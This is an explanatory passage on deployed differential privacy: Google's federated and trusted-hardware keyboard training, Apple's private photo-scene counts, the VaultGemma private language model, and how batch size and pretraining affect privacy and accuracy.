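Google can't choose phones at random, because a phone takes part only when it is charging and has a suitable network connection. The privacy proofs for random batches therefore don't apply. Xu and colleagues instead used the algorithm described earlier, whose noise partly cancels between rounds, and limited how often each phone could take part. With a million phones and 6,500 per round, it takes about 153 rounds for every phone to take part once, so each would take part about 20 times over 3,000 rounds. This repeated participation makes strong privacy difficult for languages with few users.

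### Apple's photo scenes

Apple's system adds noise on the phone, but it counts photographs instead of training a network. According to Apple's *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy*, an existing model on the phone labels each photograph with categories such as "person" or "sky". If the owner has agreed to share analytics, the phone randomly picks one pair of location and category, such as Central Park and "person". It encodes the pair as a long list of 0s with a single 1, then flips each entry with some probability.

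The phone splits the noisy list into two shares and encrypts them for two servers. Each server adds up the shares from a group of 150,000 phones, adds more noise, and publishes the total only if enough phones have contributed. Users must trust that nobody holds both servers' keys, but the privacy of the published counts does not depend on trusting either server, because both add noise. The servers also check that the hidden lists are valid, so that a dishonest phone can't distort the counts with extreme values.

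Apple learned how often each of 4.5 million combinations of place and category occurs, and has used the results since iOS 16 to choose cover pictures for photo collections. The privacy guarantee applies to one set of counts. When the article appeared, Apple had not yet worked out the combined privacy loss for people who contribute to several sets. The system shows that secure sums with distributed noise work at a large scale, but it is not evidence of how accurate a network would be after thousands of rounds of training.

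### The move to trusted hardware

Google has since moved keyboard training from the phones to trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of server processors. They hide the data in memory from the server's operator and let outsiders verify which program is running.

Zhang, Ramage and colleagues expected such hardware to become more important in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023). *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) proposed moving gradient computation from phones to this hardware. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues described a version for statistics about how people use their devices in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025). *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, cites the fragility and overhead of cryptographic noise shares as reasons for moving to such hardware.

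*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the first results for training keyboard models. Each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once, with a policy listing the programs allowed to read it. A separate group of protected servers holds the keys and releases them only to those programs. The programs are public, so outsiders can check that they add the required noise before releasing a model.

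If a program restarted after a crash and repeated a round whose result it had already released, it would publish a second result with fresh noise, and an observer could average the two to reduce the noise. The key servers therefore record the last release. For example, a program that releases a model every ten rounds and fails in round 206 may restart only from a state saved in rounds 200 to 205.

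The new system uses more of the available phones. Under the old system, 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones contributed to a Japanese model in 38 days. The new system collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used all of it. Phones no longer have to stay connected while they compute a gradient.

Collecting the data first also reduces the noise. For an English model, Google had 11.8 million uploads and used 6,500 per round, so it could run about 1,800 rounds before reusing any upload.

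| English keyboard model | Training on phones | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds any phone can take part in, out of 5,000 | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between two uses of the same phone | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise needed for ρ = 0.232, relative to the clipping threshold | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| ρ of the models compared in a live test | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| The same guarantee as ε, at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.3 | 4.7 |
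| Training time of the models in the live test | two months | three weeks |

The live test had 3.5 million phones in each group. Typing speed and the share of words users corrected were about the same with both models. Daly and colleagues describe the new privacy budget as three times smaller. This is true of ρ, but ε falls by less than half.

The gain in privacy comes from the better schedule, which cryptography alone can't provide when phones are available only now and then. Protocols such as DisAgg, which Mehmood and colleagues designed for large groups of phones, compute each sum more efficiently, but clients must still compute updates during the round.

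Hospitals are usually available when needed, so they would gain less from the schedule. With trusted hardware, though, the program could add noise once, and since no hospital would know its value, they wouldn't need extra noise to protect against collusion. But the hospitals would have to send out their patients' records, in encrypted form. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted hardware has known security limitations. A successful attack on it could expose whole records, while an attacker who broke secure aggregation would get only gradients with some noise in them. The hospitals would also have to trust the chip makers, which in Google's case are AMD and Intel.

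So far, Google has used the new system for models with up to 10 million parameters. Daly and colleagues expect much larger models to need graphics processors and faster communication between the protected machines.

### A language model from one trusted trainer

The largest differentially private models come from trainers who hold all the data themselves. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters that Google released that year. Google held all the text, computed all the gradients and added the noise itself, so training the model did not test secure aggregation or noise shares. The model does show what accuracy one trainer with enormous amounts of data and computing power can reach at a stated ε.

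The guarantee of ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ protects single sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), not whole documents or people. Google sampled some documents up to seven times. For a sequence that occurs seven times, the general rule for groups gives a weaker guarantee of ε = 14 and δ ≈ 0.0009. A fact about someone that appears on thousands of web pages has practically no protection.

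The table compares the model's scores with those of two models trained without differential privacy: Gemma 3, also from Google, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test, per cent correct | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
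| Questions about social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| Factual questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's team concludes that private training now gives models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier. This is roughly right, although GPT-2 is clearly better than VaultGemma at choosing continuations. Privacy explains only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses the older design and data of Gemma 2. The largest relative loss is on factual questions. This is plausible, since a fact that appears in only a few training sequences is hard for a model to learn when its output barely depends on any one of them.

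The team also tested for memorisation by giving the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They found no memorised passages, exact or approximate, whereas all the earlier Gemma models had memorised some.

### Why large batches help

VaultGemma was trained on batches of about 518,000 sequences. For each parameter, the noise added to the sum of the gradients had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the clipping threshold. After division by the batch size, the noise vector across all billion parameters had a length of only about 4 per cent of the threshold. With the same noise and a batch of 500, its length would have been 39 times the threshold, which is the maximum length of a clipped gradient.

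A larger batch uses each record more often, which increases the privacy loss, but it also allows more noise, which reduces the loss by more. Xu and colleagues trained keyboard models with 500 phones per round and noise of 0.54 times the threshold, then with 6,500 phones and noise of 7 times the threshold. The noise in the average was the same, and the second version was as accurate or slightly better. Because ρ falls with the square of the noise, the privacy loss from one participation is 168 times smaller in the second version. Each phone takes part 13 times as often, so adding up ρ over all its participations gives a total about 13 times smaller.

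Hospitals soon can't enlarge the batch any further, because it can't be larger than their combined dataset. Suppose 100 hospitals use all 50,000 of their combined records in each of 1,000 steps, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The noise vector is then about 7 times as long as the clipping threshold for a network with a million parameters, and about 0.2 times as long for a model with 1,000.

### Starting from public data

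Pretraining lets the hospitals train such a small model and still benefit from a large network's capabilities. They could take a network that someone else has trained on public data, use it to turn each record into a list of features, and train only a final classifier on these features. The pretraining does not reduce any patient's privacy.

PEA, a system by Capano and colleagues, also moves work out of the encrypted part of training. Clients extract features from their own images, and the servers train only a logistic regression on the encrypted features. On CIFAR-10 images, this was 100 times faster than training a convolutional network and equally accurate. Training only a logistic regression also makes the loss convex. If the feature extractor is fixed in advance, the convex theorems therefore bound how far the private classifier falls short of the best classifier on those features, but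 not how good the features are.

Pretraining also helps when all the parameters remain trainable. Xu and colleagues pretrained their keyboard models on public web pages and then needed about 1,000 fewer rounds on users' phones to reach the same accuracy. Fewer rounds mean less privacy loss for the same noise. They used only half of the public dataset because further pretraining did not necessarily improve the final model.

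Starting from a lower loss also improves the nonconvex accuracy bounds, as with the warm start described earlier. The effect is small, because halving the simple bound on the gradient length requires reducing the initial excess loss to a sixteenth of its value.

The number of parameters d may matter more, because the worst-case error of private training grows with √d/(εN). VaultGemma is consistent with this. It has a billion parameters, but its 13 trillion training tokens make N about 13 billion sequences, so with ε = 2 the expression is about 10⁻⁶. For a model of the same size trained on the hospitals' 50,000 records with ε = 1, it is 0.6, so the theory guarantees almost nothing about that model's accuracy.

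But the worst case may be far from typical after pretraining. Suppose that near its minimum the loss is ½ Σ hⱼ(θⱼ − θⱼ*)², where hⱼ is the curvature for parameter j and θ* is the minimum. Adding noise of standard deviation σ to every parameter then raises the expected loss by ½σ² Σ hⱼ. If the model has a billion parameters and every curvature is 1, the increase is 500 million times σ². If only 100 of the curvatures are 1 and the rest are zero, the increase is 50σ², however many parameters the model has. A pretrained network may be close to the second case, because it has already learned most of what the new task requires and only a few directions in parameter space still matter for that task.

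This would mean that the effective dimension is much smaller than d, which doesn't contradict the lower bounds. The keyboard results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, because shorter training reduces the privacy loss regardless of the curvature.

### When public data is sensitive

Private fine-tuning protects the hospitals' patients, but not the people whose text or pictures were used to pretrain the model. Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini raised concerns about this practice in a 2024 position paper, which Google's VaultGemma team cites. The team argues that a model may have memorised personal details before private training begins, and that the noise added during that training doesn't remove them. Calling such a model private could give a false sense of security, especially if anyone can download its parameters and search them for training text.

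Text on a public web page may also have been posted by mistake, or by someone other than the person it describes, and filters catch only some of this text. Pretraining data that resembles the hospitals' records is likely to be the most useful, but medical data could be even more sensitive than web text.

Private pretraining avoids most of this problem but lowers accuracy, as VaultGemma's scores show. Google trained VaultGemma with an existing vocabulary that was built without differential privacy, so the guarantee covers the training of the parameters but not the choice of tokens. Hospitals could fine-tune such a model privately on their own records. Both the original text and the patients would then have a guarantee, but the hospitals would start with a weaker model than they could get elsewhere.
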